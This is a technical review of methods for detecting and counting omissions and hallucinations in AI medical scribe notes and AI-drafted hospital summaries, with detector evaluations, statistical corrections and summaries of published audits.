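Both detectors failed when a note omitted the main statement of a fact but still mentioned the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the optimised prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce.

These notes are complete under the rule the team used in its own census, so the detectors were right not to flag them. Fox and colleagues suggest that auditors who need each fact under its proper heading check the facts section by section. The task would then be to find misplaced text.

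The team found a more serious problem when it tested the detectors on 261 notes from its census of commercial scribes. The census panel had verified an omission in 87 of the notes and found nothing wrong with the other 174.

| Detector | Altered notes caught | Clean notes flagged | Real notes with an omission caught | Real notes without a finding flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
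| Optimised prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both detectors caught far more omissions but also raised seven to eight times as many false alarms. The benchmark's clean notes had been repaired until they contained nearly every fact on the sheet, whereas real notes are less complete. The optimised prompt gave 10 out of 10 to only 55.8% of the notes without a finding, so flagging every note that scored lower no longer worked. Some of the false alarms may also be real omissions that the census's strict standard excluded.

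A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold on its own notes. When the team did this for the optimised prompt, it caught 32.2% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The best whole-note judge, at its original setting, caught 29.9% with a false-alarm rate of 9.8%. The optimised prompt's advantage was much smaller here than on the benchmark, where the whole-note judge had been almost useless.

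The pipeline's flags were still informative. It flagged 45 notes that had a verified omission, and in 34 of them a flag named the same fact that the panel had verified as omitted, although software made this comparison by matching words.

### OmitEHR

Listing every fact works for a ten-minute consultation, but a hospital chart can contain hundreds of sentences, most of which don't belong in a summary. *OmitEHR* uses doctors' summaries to learn which sentences to include.

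1. The team took 5,000 internal medicine admissions, with 2.9 million sentences in their notes. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence by whether the doctor's summary stated it directly, reflected it indirectly or left it out.
2. A small language model learned to predict these labels from the sentence, its position in the chart and the sentences around it.
3. For a new admission, the model ranks every sentence by how likely a doctor would be to include it.
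4. A larger model checks whether the AI summary covers the top 100. The sentences it doesn't cover become candidate omissions, in order of rank.

Only the last step needs a large model, so a check costs between 3 and 13 cents. Having a large model rate every sentence costs roughly six times as much. The cost of the last step doesn't grow with the length of the chart.

Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries. They also reviewed ten candidates per summary from a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini rated the importance of every sentence.

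| Candidates confirmed as meaningful omissions | OmitEHR | LLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| By both clinicians | 28.4% | 6.8% |
| By at least one clinician, top candidate only | 48.0% | 52.0% |

The two systems were about equal on the first candidate, but OmitEHR did better further down the list. When the clinicians rejected a candidate, they usually considered it unimportant.

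The review had no decoys, such as sentences that the summary already covered, so it can't show how readily the clinicians would have confirmed anything they saw. They also read a language model's short explanation of each candidate, which may have made the candidate seem more important.

These percentages measure what share of the candidates were real omissions. The team couldn't measure what share of all real omissions the system found, because it didn't have the budget for clinicians to read whole charts. That share may be modest, since the top 100 sentences included only 52% of those that the doctor's own summary had stated or reflected. OmitEHR never checks sentences outside the top 100, although charts repeat information, so some of what those sentences say may also have been in the top 100.

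A model trained on doctors' summaries also learns what doctors habitually leave out. If a hospital's doctors rarely mention pending test results, OmitEHR will tend to rank those results low, and an audit based on it could miss the omissions the hospital most needs to fix.

### CARE

OmitEHR gives the reviewer a short list but does not guarantee a limit on how many errors the list misses. Bedi and colleagues designed CARE to limit missed errors, however long the list has to be. It uses conformal methods, which use a labelled sample to set a threshold that keeps the error rate on new cases below a chosen limit.

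GPT-5 first labels the errors in a set of calibration documents. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then scores how well the source supports each sentence of the summary, and CARE flags every sentence that scores at or below a threshold. Suppose that at some threshold, k of the n calibration documents still contain at least one hallucination that CARE hasn't flagged. CARE chooses the lowest threshold for which

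(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ 0.15.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next document as a failure. With 350 calibration documents, k can be at most 51. The probability that a new document contains an unflagged hallucination is then at most 15%. A hospital can choose a stricter limit, but reviewers will have more flags to read.

For omissions, CARE needs two thresholds, because an omission is a source sentence that is both important and absent from the summary. It tests pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the pairs that show the reviewer the most sentences, and stops at the first pair it can't certify. It then uses the certified pair that gives the reviewer the fewest sentences to read. The two thresholds have to be calibrated together, because calibrating only the importance threshold and then adding the other left between 19% and 50% of the omissions unseen, depending on the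 dataset.

With 95% confidence in the calibration, CARE is guaranteed to show the reviewer at least 85% of the omissions in a document on average. A hospital could easily misread this as meaning that 85% of summaries are safe. The guarantee would still hold if every summary had 20 omissions and CARE missed three in each, which would leave every summary incomplete. On long documents, CARE missed at least one omission in 56% to 94% of cases.

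The guarantee also depends on the new documents resembling the calibration set. A hospital that calibrates CARE on general medicine can't assume the guarantee holds for cardiac surgery, or for every group of patients within general medicine. And the guarantee covers only errors that GPT-5 labelled. When Bedi and colleagues instead used clinicians' labels for a small set of ACI-Bench visits, CARE missed 6.7% of the omissions according to one clinician and 21.0% according to the other, which is over the limit.

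On five datasets, the average miss rates stayed within the limit for both hallucinations and omissions, but reviewers had to read more to check for omissions. CARE flagged between 8% and 24% of the summary sentences as possible hallucinations, which is manageable. For omissions, it showed reviewers 29% of the source sentences in ACI-Bench, 62% in the MIMIC hospital data, and 66% in a private set of discharge summaries, where reviewers had about 236 sentences to read per patient.

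A stricter definition of an omission would reduce that workload more than a better detector, which would make little difference. GPT-5 labelled 61% of the source sentences in the private set as omissions, but the summaries were a tenth of the length of their sources and couldn't have included all of those sentences.

Three clinicians also tried CARE in a preliminary study of 75 reviews. Without it, they highlighted 50.4% of the omissions. With it, 79.0% were either highlighted by a clinician or flagged by CARE, and the reviews took no longer. But this measure counts every flagged omission as found, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own highlights rose only to 60.3%, which could be due to chance. (CARE's flags covered just 56.7% of the omissions here, so the study presumably used a looser setting than the 15% limit.)

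The edited summaries are a better test of whether the flags help patients, and they didn't show the benefit. In an automated check, clinicians had reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without CARE. They were also about as likely to edit a hallucinated sentence that CARE hadn't flagged as one it had flagged.

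## Turning labelled errors into rates

The same list of errors can produce very different percentages, depending on what the auditor divides it by. These are the usual choices:

| Rate | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sentence rate | sentences with an error ÷ sentences checked |
| Fact rate | facts missing or wrong ÷ facts on the fact sheet |
| Errors per note | errors ÷ notes |
| Note-level rate | notes with at least one error ÷ notes |
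| Encounter rate | encounters with at least one faulty text ÷ encounters |

The last two differ when an encounter produces more than one text. One of the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested wrote two notes for each of 141 consultations, and 60 of the 282 notes (21.3%) had a verified failure. The share of consultations with at least one faulty note could be anywhere from 21.3%, if the faulty notes always came in pairs, to 42.6%, if they never did.

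### Sentences in the note and sentences in the transcript

Auditors usually divide the number of hallucinations by the number of sentences in the generated text, because any of those sentences could contain something unsupported. They divide the number of omissions by the number of sentences in the source, because the generated text could have left out any of them.

Both choices are sensible, but both percentages can change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If the doctor and patient make more small talk, the transcript gets longer and the omission rate falls, although the note is no better. A scribe can lower its hallucination rate by adding true but trivial sentences. Layout can also affect the rates. Asgari and colleagues asked for "broken sentences" in one prompt and single words instead of sentences in a later one, so a "sentence" may not have been the same amount of text in both experiments.

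Dividing omissions by the number of facts on a fact sheet keeps small talk out of the denominator. A note that leaves out two of 25 required facts has an omission rate of 8%. The average transcript in the Asgari audit has 110 sentences, so dividing by sentences instead would give a rate under 2% for the same two omissions, if each fact took up one sentence.

Dividing by the number of notes puts both kinds of error on the same footing:

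| Asgari audit, 450 notes | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in error | 191 | 1,712 |
| Sentence rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.80 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Going by the sentence rates, omissions look a little over twice as common as hallucinations. Per note, they are nine times as common.

### From sentences to notes

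A clinician with a draft to sign wants to know how likely it is to contain an error. The notes in the Asgari audit averaged about 29 sentences. If every sentence had the same 1.47% chance of being a hallucination, independently of the others, the share of notes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 0.35, or 35%.

This is less than the 0.42 hallucinations per note because some notes would have two or more by chance.

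But the errors weren't independent. The 25 notes from the experiment in which GPT-4 listed the facts first contained 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Doing the calculation separately for that experiment and for the other 425 notes lowers the estimated share of notes with a hallucination from 35% to about 31%. The estimate would be lower still if hallucinations also clustered within notes, for example because one garbled passage in a transcript led to several false sentences. If every affected note had three hallucinations, only 14% of notes would be affected.

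The census by Fox and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. It has 618 verified findings in 565 notes, or 1.09 per note. If these were scattered at random, about two-thirds of the notes would have at least one, but only 31.3% did. The median note had none and the worst had 18. Much of the gap comes from duplicates, since several searches often found the same error. If the roughly 265 distinct errors were scattered at random, about 37% of the notes would have at least one, which is much closer to 31.3%. The remaining gap suggests that errors do cluster somewhat. If so, a clinician who finds one error in a draft has good reason to read the rest more carefully.

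Averages can also hide large differences between versions of a system. The Asgari audit's average of 0.64 major omissions per note covers both a prompt that produced 61 major omissions in 25 notes and a later revision of that prompt that produced none.

### Wilson intervals and whole consultations

An audit of 100 notes will rarely give exactly the same rate as an audit of the next 100. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For the share of notes with an error, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

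[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of notes and z is 1.96. For 177 faulty notes out of 565, the 95% interval runs from 27.6% to 35.3%.

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same answer here but fails for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. A physician upheld 20 of the 21 census findings, for which the simple formula gives an upper limit of 104% and the Wilson formula gives 99.2%.

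Both formulas treat the notes as independent. In the census, each consultation usually led to four notes, and a consultation with poor audio could spoil several of them. Fox and colleagues therefore resampled whole consultations:

1. Draw 142 consultations at random from the 142 in the census, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the notes from each consultation drawn and calculate the share with an error.
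3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining range is the interval.

This gave 27.0% to 35.6%, only slightly wider than the Wilson interval. Resampling made much more difference when they counted candidates instead of notes. The stricter of their two model reviewers verified 9.3% of 1,295 candidates, with a Wilson interval of 7.9% to 11.1%. Resampling the 87 consultations widened the interval to 6.0% to 12.9%, which is about as precise as an estimate from only 270 independent candidates.

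Resampling fails when every result is the same. In another sample, an independent clinician upheld all 12 findings, so every resample also gives 100% and the resampling interval has no width. The Wilson interval for the same data has a lower limit of 75.8%.

None of these intervals accounts for how the choice of consultations affects the rate. In the census, 43.4% of the notes from PriMock57 had a verified failure, compared with 28.3% of those from ACI-Bench, so a different mix of the two would have changed the overall rate. The intervals also leave out variation in the reviewing. Fox and colleagues ran their panel of language models once and don't know how much a second run would differ.

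### When an audit finds no errors

The rate of serious errors may be above zero even when an audit finds none. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give surgeons a rule for estimating how high such a rate could be. If a complication has not happened in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. They recommend the rule for samples of more than 30.

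The configuration in the Asgari audit with no major omissions had only 25 notes, so an exact calculation is better. It finds the rate p at which 25 clean notes in a row would still happen one time in twenty:

(1 − p)²⁵ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.11.

The true share of notes with a major omission could therefore be as high as 11%. A statistics page from the University of York, *single event*, uses a stricter cut-off of one in forty, which raises the limit to nearly 14%. The team would have needed about 300 notes without a major omission to bring the limit down to 1% under the one-in-twenty rule.

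Even 11% may be too optimistic. The calculation assumes that Asgari and colleagues chose the configuration before seeing its results, but they singled it out as one of the two best of 18. They had also compared successive prompts on the same consultations, and a prompt can improve on those without improving as much on new ones, so a fair test would use consultations they had not already used.

### Comparing two products

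Suppose 30% of one scribe's notes contain an error and 40% of another's do. A hospital that wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 95% confidence level, needs roughly this many notes from each:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.4, that is about 350 notes per scribe. Rates of 5% and 15% are also ten points apart but need only about 140, because rates near zero vary less from sample to sample.

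Many audits are much smaller than this. When Fox and colleagues re-reviewed 115 of their notes, the interval for the note-level rate was 20.5% to 36.6%. They warn that a sample of this size won't distinguish two products whose rates differ by ten percentage points. With 115 notes from each of the two scribes in the example, the hospital would have only a little over a one in three chance of detecting the difference.

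An audit comparing two scribes can use fewer consultations if it gives both scribes the same ones, because a difficult consultation then affects both. If exactly one scribe made an error in 30% of the consultations, about 230 consultations would be enough. Having one scribe write several notes about each consultation helps much less, since those notes tend to share their errors.

### Estimating the errors that both reviewers missed

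The calculations so far assume that the reviewers found every error. When two reviewers search the same notes separately, the overlap between their lists can indicate how many errors both missed. Petersen devised this method, called capture-recapture, in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord (Webster and Kemp, 2012, *Estimating Omissions from Searches*).

Suppose each reviewer finds 40 errors, and 25 of them are on both lists. The second reviewer found 25 of the first reviewer's 40, or 62.5%. If the second reviewer found 62.5% of all the errors, there must be 40 ÷ 0.625 = 64. The two lists contain 55 different errors, so both reviewers missed nine. As a formula,

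missed by both = (found only by A × found only by B) ÷ found by both = (15 × 15) ÷ 25 = 9.

For the standard version of the problem, Webster and Kemp derive a more exact average of 11 missed errors, with a standard deviation of nearly 6. Their formula requires the reviewers to have at least three errors in common. In the earlier example, the two reviewers each flagged five of 100 sentences and agreed on one, which is too small an overlap for the formula. The simple method gives an estimate of 16 missed errors, but here it is hardly better than a guess.

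*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which applied the method to French hospital data, lists the conditions the method depends on. Three of them are especially hard to meet in an audit.

Every error on each list has to be real. False alarms are less likely than real errors to appear on both lists, so they make the overlap look too small. If each reviewer's list included five false alarms that the other reviewer had not flagged, removing them would lower the estimate from nine to four.

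The reviewers also have to search independently, and every error has to be equally easy to find. Suppose the notes contain 50 obvious errors, of which each reviewer finds 70%, and 50 subtle ones, of which each finds 10%. On average, each reviewer would find 40 errors, with 25 in common, as in the example. The estimate would still be nine missed errors, but the true number would be 45. *Data quality in population-based cancer registration* describes the same problem in cancer registers, where the method overestimates a register's completeness when the sources depend on each other.

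Reviewers of clinical notes are likely to overlook the same subtle errors, so once someone has removed the false alarms, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. The two doctors who read each note for Asgari and colleagues also used software that highlighted the closest matching passages, which could have caused both to miss the same mistake. A human and a language model might make a better pair if they tend to miss different things. In either case, the auditor has to keep both original lists, because a final list of agreed errors doesn't show who found each one. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), the method needs separate counts of the defects found only by the first inspector, only by the second and by both.

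### Correcting for an imperfect detector

A hospital that checks its notes with an LLM judge knows what share of them the judge flagged, which is not the share with errors. The judge misses some faulty notes and flags some sound ones. If s is its sensitivity (the share of faulty notes it flags), a is its false-alarm rate (the share of sound notes it flags) and r is the true share of faulty notes, then the flagged share is

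f = s × r + a × (1 − r).

Solving for r gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

r = (f − a) ÷ (s − a).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for LLM judges. The hospital first has clinicians label a calibration set of notes, then measures s and a on it.

The pipeline that checks notes for missing facts shows how much depends on that set. Its sensitivity and false-alarm rate were 24.6% and 2.7% on the artificial benchmark, but 51.7% and 22.4% on real scribe notes. This is what a hospital would conclude from each pair:

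| Share of notes flagged | True share, using the benchmark's figures | True share, using the real notes' figures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | Below zero |
| 30% | Above 100% | 26% |

A hospital that gets an impossible estimate can at least tell that something is wrong. The 33% is more dangerous because it looks plausible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction in a study of scientific peer review, sets the estimate to zero when the flagged share is below the false-alarm rate. Reporting zero would be misleading if a hospital's detector didn't suit its notes.

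The 26% is also very uncertain. Lee and colleagues give an interval that allows for errors in measuring s and a as well as for the sample of notes. The calibration set here had 87 notes with an omission and 174 without. If the hospital had run the pipeline on 500 notes, the interval would run from about 3% to 49%. Running it on every note the hospital ever produced would narrow this only to between 7% and 43%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set, so the hospital would do better to pay clinicians to label more notes.

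The interval is so wide because the formula divides by s − a, which is only 0.29 here, so any error in f or a more than triples. If a detector flags sound notes nearly as often as faulty ones, no correction can make its results usable. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues tested a method whose obvious flagging rule flagged nearly every note, including 98.7% of the clean ones. They argue that a detection rate can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate.

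A flagged share of zero can't be corrected either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and flagged nothing in one batch, though it was known to miss most failures. The paper concludes that the true rate can't be inferred from such a result. It also warns against mixing units, because it measured the judge's sensitivity as the share of failure patterns caught but the flagged share as a share of single conversation turns. An auditor would make this mistake by using the share of omissions caught to correct the share of notes flagged.

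Comparing two scribes raises another problem, because a detector may work better on one scribe's notes than on the other's. In this invented example, scribe B is better than scribe A, but its notes are terse and set off more false alarms:

| | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of faulty notes | 30% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 25% |
| Share flagged | 22% | 32% |
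| Corrected with scribe A's calibration | 30% | 55% |

A hospital that had calibrated the detector only on scribe A would conclude that scribe B was nearly twice as bad. This can happen with real judges. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models mark two other models' answers to exam questions in mathematics and biology. One judge had an s − a of 0.38 for one model's biology answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, a shared calibration made the better model look worse, and the interval excluded the correct value. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model first, and sharing the calibration only if the results are similar, but this requires much of the labelling that sharing was meant to save.

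### Severity-weighted totals

To combine errors of different grades into one figure, an auditor can give each grade a weight and add up the results:

weighted total = (major errors × weight of a major error) + minor errors

The weights are a matter of judgement, and they can decide which system ranks higher. Two of the experiments by Asgari and colleagues, which produced 25 notes each, show this. One experiment used a method that listed the facts first, and the other used a method that filled in a structured form.

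| Omissions | Facts first | Structured form |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 47 | 61 |
| Minor | 188 | 130 |
| Total, if a major omission counts as 3 minor ones | 329 | 313 |
| Total, if a major omission counts as 5 minor ones | 423 | 435 |

The structured form has the lower total when the weight is 3, but the facts-first method does when the weight is 5. Auditors should therefore set the weights before they see the results and publish the count for each grade, so that readers can apply their own weights.

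Filtering also affects the total. Fox and colleagues graded 476 of 617 findings as critical, 140 as supporting and only one as peripheral. An importance filter and a strict panel had already removed most of the trivial candidates, so a weighted total would make the average error look more serious than it is.

### Duplicates and classes nobody looked for

Duplicates also distort a weighted total, because an error found by several searches is weighted several times. Fox and colleagues had a language model group findings in the same note that a single correction would fix, which left about 265 distinct errors. They checked 24 of the merged groups by hand and found none clearly wrong. Grouping findings by how similar their descriptions were instead gave between 352 and 529 errors, depending on the similarity threshold.

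Some classes contained far more duplicates than others. The 93 findings about invented names and sexes came to about 49 distinct errors, but the 42 about examinations that never happened came to only 13. Counting findings makes invented examinations look almost half as common as invented names and sexes, when the true figure is closer to a quarter. The note-level rate avoids this because a note with one error counts once, however many searches found that error.

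An error class that nobody looked for is harder to spot in a results table, because readers can easily mistake a blank for zero. Fox and colleagues didn't search specifically for wrong drug terminology and codes, or for biased and stigmatising language, so they list both classes as not measured. The Davis physicians had reported bias in 1.1% of their notes. At that rate, a census of this size would include about six biased notes.

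The census measured some classes of error only partly. It included one open-ended search for anything the targeted searches had missed, and software sorted that search's 196 verified findings into classes by keyword. The software had no keywords for misplaced text, so it assigned none of the findings to that class. The published count of 46 misplaced passages therefore comes entirely from the targeted search and is probably too low.

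## What audits of scribes and hospital summaries have found

The most detailed recent audit of commercial scribes is the August 2026 census by Fox and colleagues, which covered 565 notes written by three products from 142 consultations. Under its strict review standard, 177 notes (31.3%) had at least one verified failure. The rate was 24.8% when invented identities and dates were not counted.

Scribe A had a verified failure in 21.3% of its notes, scribe B in 40.4% and scribe C in 42.3%. Scribe A received typed transcripts while the others received audio recordings, so these rates don't show which product is best. The ranking also depends on which errors count as failures. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers scribe C's rate by 12 percentage points and scribe A's by 2.9, and scribe C then no longer has the highest rate.

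Fox and colleagues sorted most of the 618 findings into 17 groups. These are the five largest:

| Group | Findings | Distinct errors (approx.) | Scribes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | 47 | A, B, C | The patient takes ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, and the note lists nifedipine, a blood pressure drug |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | A, B, C | The patient's name is inaudible, and the note calls them "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
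| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 32 | A | The clinician suspects gastroenteritis, and the note has the advice but no diagnosis |
| Invented dates | 44 | 20 | B, C | "Yesterday" becomes a calendar date |
| Examinations that never happened | 42 | 13 | B, C | The note of a phone call describes a rash as if the clinician had examined it |

The number of errors in a group is a poor guide to their importance. The review panel rated 52 of the 53 missing diagnoses as highly important, but only two of the 44 invented dates. All the missing diagnoses came from scribe A, which omitted diagnoses with both of its note templates. Its vendor might be able to fix many of these errors by changing the format of the notes.

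The invented examinations came from ten consultations whose transcripts show that no examination took place. Nobody counted how many of the other consultations were also remote, so the census can't show how often scribes invent an examination when none took place.

The census also has no comparison with clinician-written notes. Fox and colleagues found discrepancies in all 98 clinician-written notes, but a different checker applied a different standard, so those results can't serve as the comparison.

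### Scribe audits with human reviewers

The audits in which people looked for errors are smaller and older. For Biro and colleagues' audit, a senior physician edited recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher playing the patient and a resident playing the doctor read each script aloud to two commercial scribes. Each scribe produced two notes per script, from readings with different residents. The residents then checked the 44 notes and found 127 errors in 31 of them (70%), an average of about four per faulty note.

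The two products made almost the same number of errors, 66 and 61, but the mix differed. One had 55 omissions and four passages of irrelevant or misplaced text, while the other had 33 omissions and 15 such passages.

Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, tested four commercial scribes and a free one between December 2024 and February 2025. They played each scribe recordings of 14 simulated visits and compared its notes with a checklist of key facts for each visit. On average, 26.3% of the facts were missing, wrong or only partly right. The rate was 46.1% for the free scribe and ranged from 16.7% to 23.3% for the commercial ones.

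Two clinicians graded the possible harm. The average note had three errors that could cause at least moderate harm. The free scribe again did worst, averaging 6.2. Across all the notes, 13 errors could have caused severe harm or death. Two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. The clinicians graded only one error as potentially fatal, in the note of a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. The doctor planned to admit the patient immediately and start an intravenous antibiotic, but the free scribe wrote that admission would be considered and that antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection.

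Anderson and colleagues took the visits and checklists from an earlier study by Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (2024). That team gave ChatGPT-4 each visit's transcript with a one-sentence instruction to write a SOAP note, and repeated this three times. The ChatGPT-4 notes averaged 23.6 errors per case, and 86.3% of these were omissions. The five scribes averaged 16.4 errors per case. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since vendors use newer models and much longer prompts.

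However, one of ChatGPT-4's notes on the pneumonia case also postponed the decision to admit the patient. Two systems tested at different times thus made the same urgent plan sound less urgent. The conversation itself may make this mistake more likely, for example if the doctor discusses several possibilities before settling on one.

In a study by Taylor and colleagues, physicians at Davis checked drafts of their own notes from real visits in July and August 2024. They reported omissions in 18% of the 356 notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. In 32% of the notes, they graded at least one concern 1 or higher. Few concerns were severe, with omissions graded 4 or 5 in seven notes and hallucinations graded 4 or 5 in nine.

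The 32% is almost the same as the 31.3% in the census by Fox and colleagues, but this is probably a coincidence, because the two audits used very different methods to find errors.

### Summaries of written records

Models that summarise charts have a different task from scribes, because someone has already written the information down. Williams and colleagues had two models summarise the same 100 emergency department visits, and two residents reviewed every summary. Both models are now obsolete, but the comparison shows which errors improved from one to the next:

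| Share of summaries with | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| A hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| An omission | 50% | 47% |
| No error | 10% | 33% |

The newer model was much better at copying facts correctly and somewhat better at not inventing them. It left out relevant information about as often, although its summaries were about a third shorter.

GPT-4's omissions were most common in the physical examination, where 20% of summaries had one, and the history of the current illness, where 10% did. Of the 48 hallucinations that the team categorised, 27 were about what should happen after the visit: follow-up appointments, medicines to continue, or advice on when to return. These errors matter because a patient or family doctor may act on them. But some of the advice may have been in the original notes, since de-identification software had removed parts of them.

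Those deletions caused another 15 of the 48 hallucinations, because GPT-4 filled the blanks with guesses. The most harmful of these was the stroke-related vertigo. A hospital that gave the model complete notes wouldn't have this problem, so the 42% probably overstates how often GPT-4 would have hallucinated in practice.

Only two other errors scored 4 or more for harm, and both were omissions. One summary didn't mention that staff had activated the emergency stroke protocol, and another left out a measurement of the patient's eye pressure.

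#### Old measurements presented as current

In AI-drafted discharge summaries at a Japanese hospital, outdated information was a bigger problem than missing information. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (Nakano and Imura, 2026) reports on 11 summaries that a commercial AI service drafted from patients' records. Nakano and Imura, both physical therapists, found errors in nine of them, counting 19 hallucinations and one omission.

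The team classified 12 of the 19 hallucinations as contextual errors, typically an early or interim assessment presented as the patient's current state. A summary might say that a patient needs help to walk when that was true only in the first week. Such errors are rarely possible in a scribe's note of a ten-minute visit, but a rehabilitation chart contains repeated measurements of the same thing. A reviewer who searches the chart for a value will find it even if it is outdated, so checking the date is essential.

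Six hallucinations were fabrications, such as illnesses the patient didn't have or diagnoses the AI inferred from symptoms. The therapists considered five of these six major, compared with five of the 12 contextual errors. With only 11 summaries, the true share of summaries with an error could be from about 52% to 95%. The summaries were drafts, which therapists corrected before using them.

#### Newborns in intensive care

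Singh and colleagues compared AI and clinician summaries for 401 newborns in India, using a list of 72 fields:

| Errors in 401 summaries | AI | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1,010 | 2,703 |
| Unsupported statements | 31 | 54 |
| Contradictions of the record | 43 | 112 |

Clinicians made 1,073 errors in the section on vital signs, more than a third of their total, often by leaving out details such as blood pressure. The AI made 148 errors there. The two did about equally well in the sections on eye disease and test results.

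The model evaluated its own output here, and the paper also reports hallucinations inconsistently. In the results, the AI scores better than the clinicians at avoiding them (0.95 against 0.78). In the discussion, it scores worse (0.692 against 0.738), and reasons are given for the worse score. The counts in the table favour the AI, so the discussion may contain figures from an earlier version.

#### Tools inside the health record

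Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues on Epic's IP Insights, a summarising tool that hospitals can buy as part of their record software. At a health system with seven hospitals, the tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters. The team built an automatic detector that splits each summary into individual claims, and ran it on 671 of the summaries. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

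Yesil Science calls these claims fabricated, but the detector can make mistakes. The team tested the detector's final version on five summaries containing 295 claims, and it disagreed with physicians on about nine. If the five summaries were typical and all nine disagreements were false alarms, about a quarter of the flags would be wrong. If all nine were missed hallucinations, the true hallucination rate would be nearly 15%. Five summaries are too few to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

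The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the patient's available notes. Hospital notes repeat each other heavily, so it didn't necessarily miss 94% of the information. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Wrenn and colleagues that found between 54% and 78% duplication. Still, a summary can't include a fact that appears only in a note the tool didn't use, and a hallucination rate doesn't measure how many such facts there were.

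Clinicians in a study by Kahl and colleagues reviewed a different set of chart summaries. They found 46 omissions and five hallucinations in the 147 summaries, according to *OmitEHR*.

Missing details were also the main concern in a live trial of discharge summaries. The ten-week pilot began in August 2025 on a 24-bed hospital unit (Stanford, 2026). The 11 physicians received AI drafts by email every morning. They could use or ignore the drafts, and had little reason to look for mistakes in those they ignored. epocrates reports that the researchers considered the safety risk minimal, but physicians gave safety feedback on only 100 of the 384 discharges.

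### Why the share of omissions varies so much

People often describe omissions as the commonest error in AI-written clinical text. Whether this is true depends heavily on how the auditors looked:

| Audit | How the reviewers found errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues (AI summaries) | A language model checked a list of 72 fields | 93% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | Raters used a checklist of key facts | 86% |
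| Biro and colleagues, product A | Residents checked notes of scripts they had read aloud | 83% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Raters used a checklist of key facts | 76% |
| Biro and colleagues, product B | Residents checked notes of scripts they had read aloud | 54% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Physicians remembered their own visits | 45% |
| Fox and colleagues | Language models ran 12 searches, then a strict review | 23% |
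| Nakano and Imura | Therapists compared each statement with the chart | 5% |

(The figure for Taylor and colleagues counts each type of error at most once per note.)

Audits that check notes against a list of facts tend to find a high share of omissions, because a note can omit any fact on the list, but an invented symptom that isn't on the list may not count as an error. Every error that Anderson and colleagues report is a fault in one of the listed facts.

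The study of newborns gives the clearest sign that an audit's method affects which kinds of error it finds. Omissions made up 93% of the errors in the AI summaries and 94% of those in the clinicians' summaries. A language model and a group of doctors are unlikely to make such a similar mix of mistakes by themselves. The figures probably match because checking any summary against a list of 72 things to include makes its errors look like omissions.

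Nakano and Imura's reviewers compared each statement in the summaries with the chart, which is good for finding false statements but poor for noticing omissions. The AI service also listed possible illnesses for the therapist to choose from, a design that favors including too much.

Omissions made up a low share of the findings in the census by Fox and colleagues, partly because only one of the 11 targeted searches looked for them. The panel also rejected a far larger share of suspected omissions than of suspected fabrications. If it had accepted suspected omissions at the same rate as suspected fabrications, omissions would have made up about 45% of the findings.

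Fox and colleagues argue that differences in method alone could produce the full published spread. Their experiment supports only part of this claim. When they re-reviewed the same candidates under different standards, the share of omissions ranged from 22.3% to 33.9%. Omissions made up only 31.1% of the candidates in that sample, so a reviewer who accepted everything would have reported a far lower share than any checklist audit. The rest of the gap must come from how the teams searched for errors, or from the scribes and consultations.

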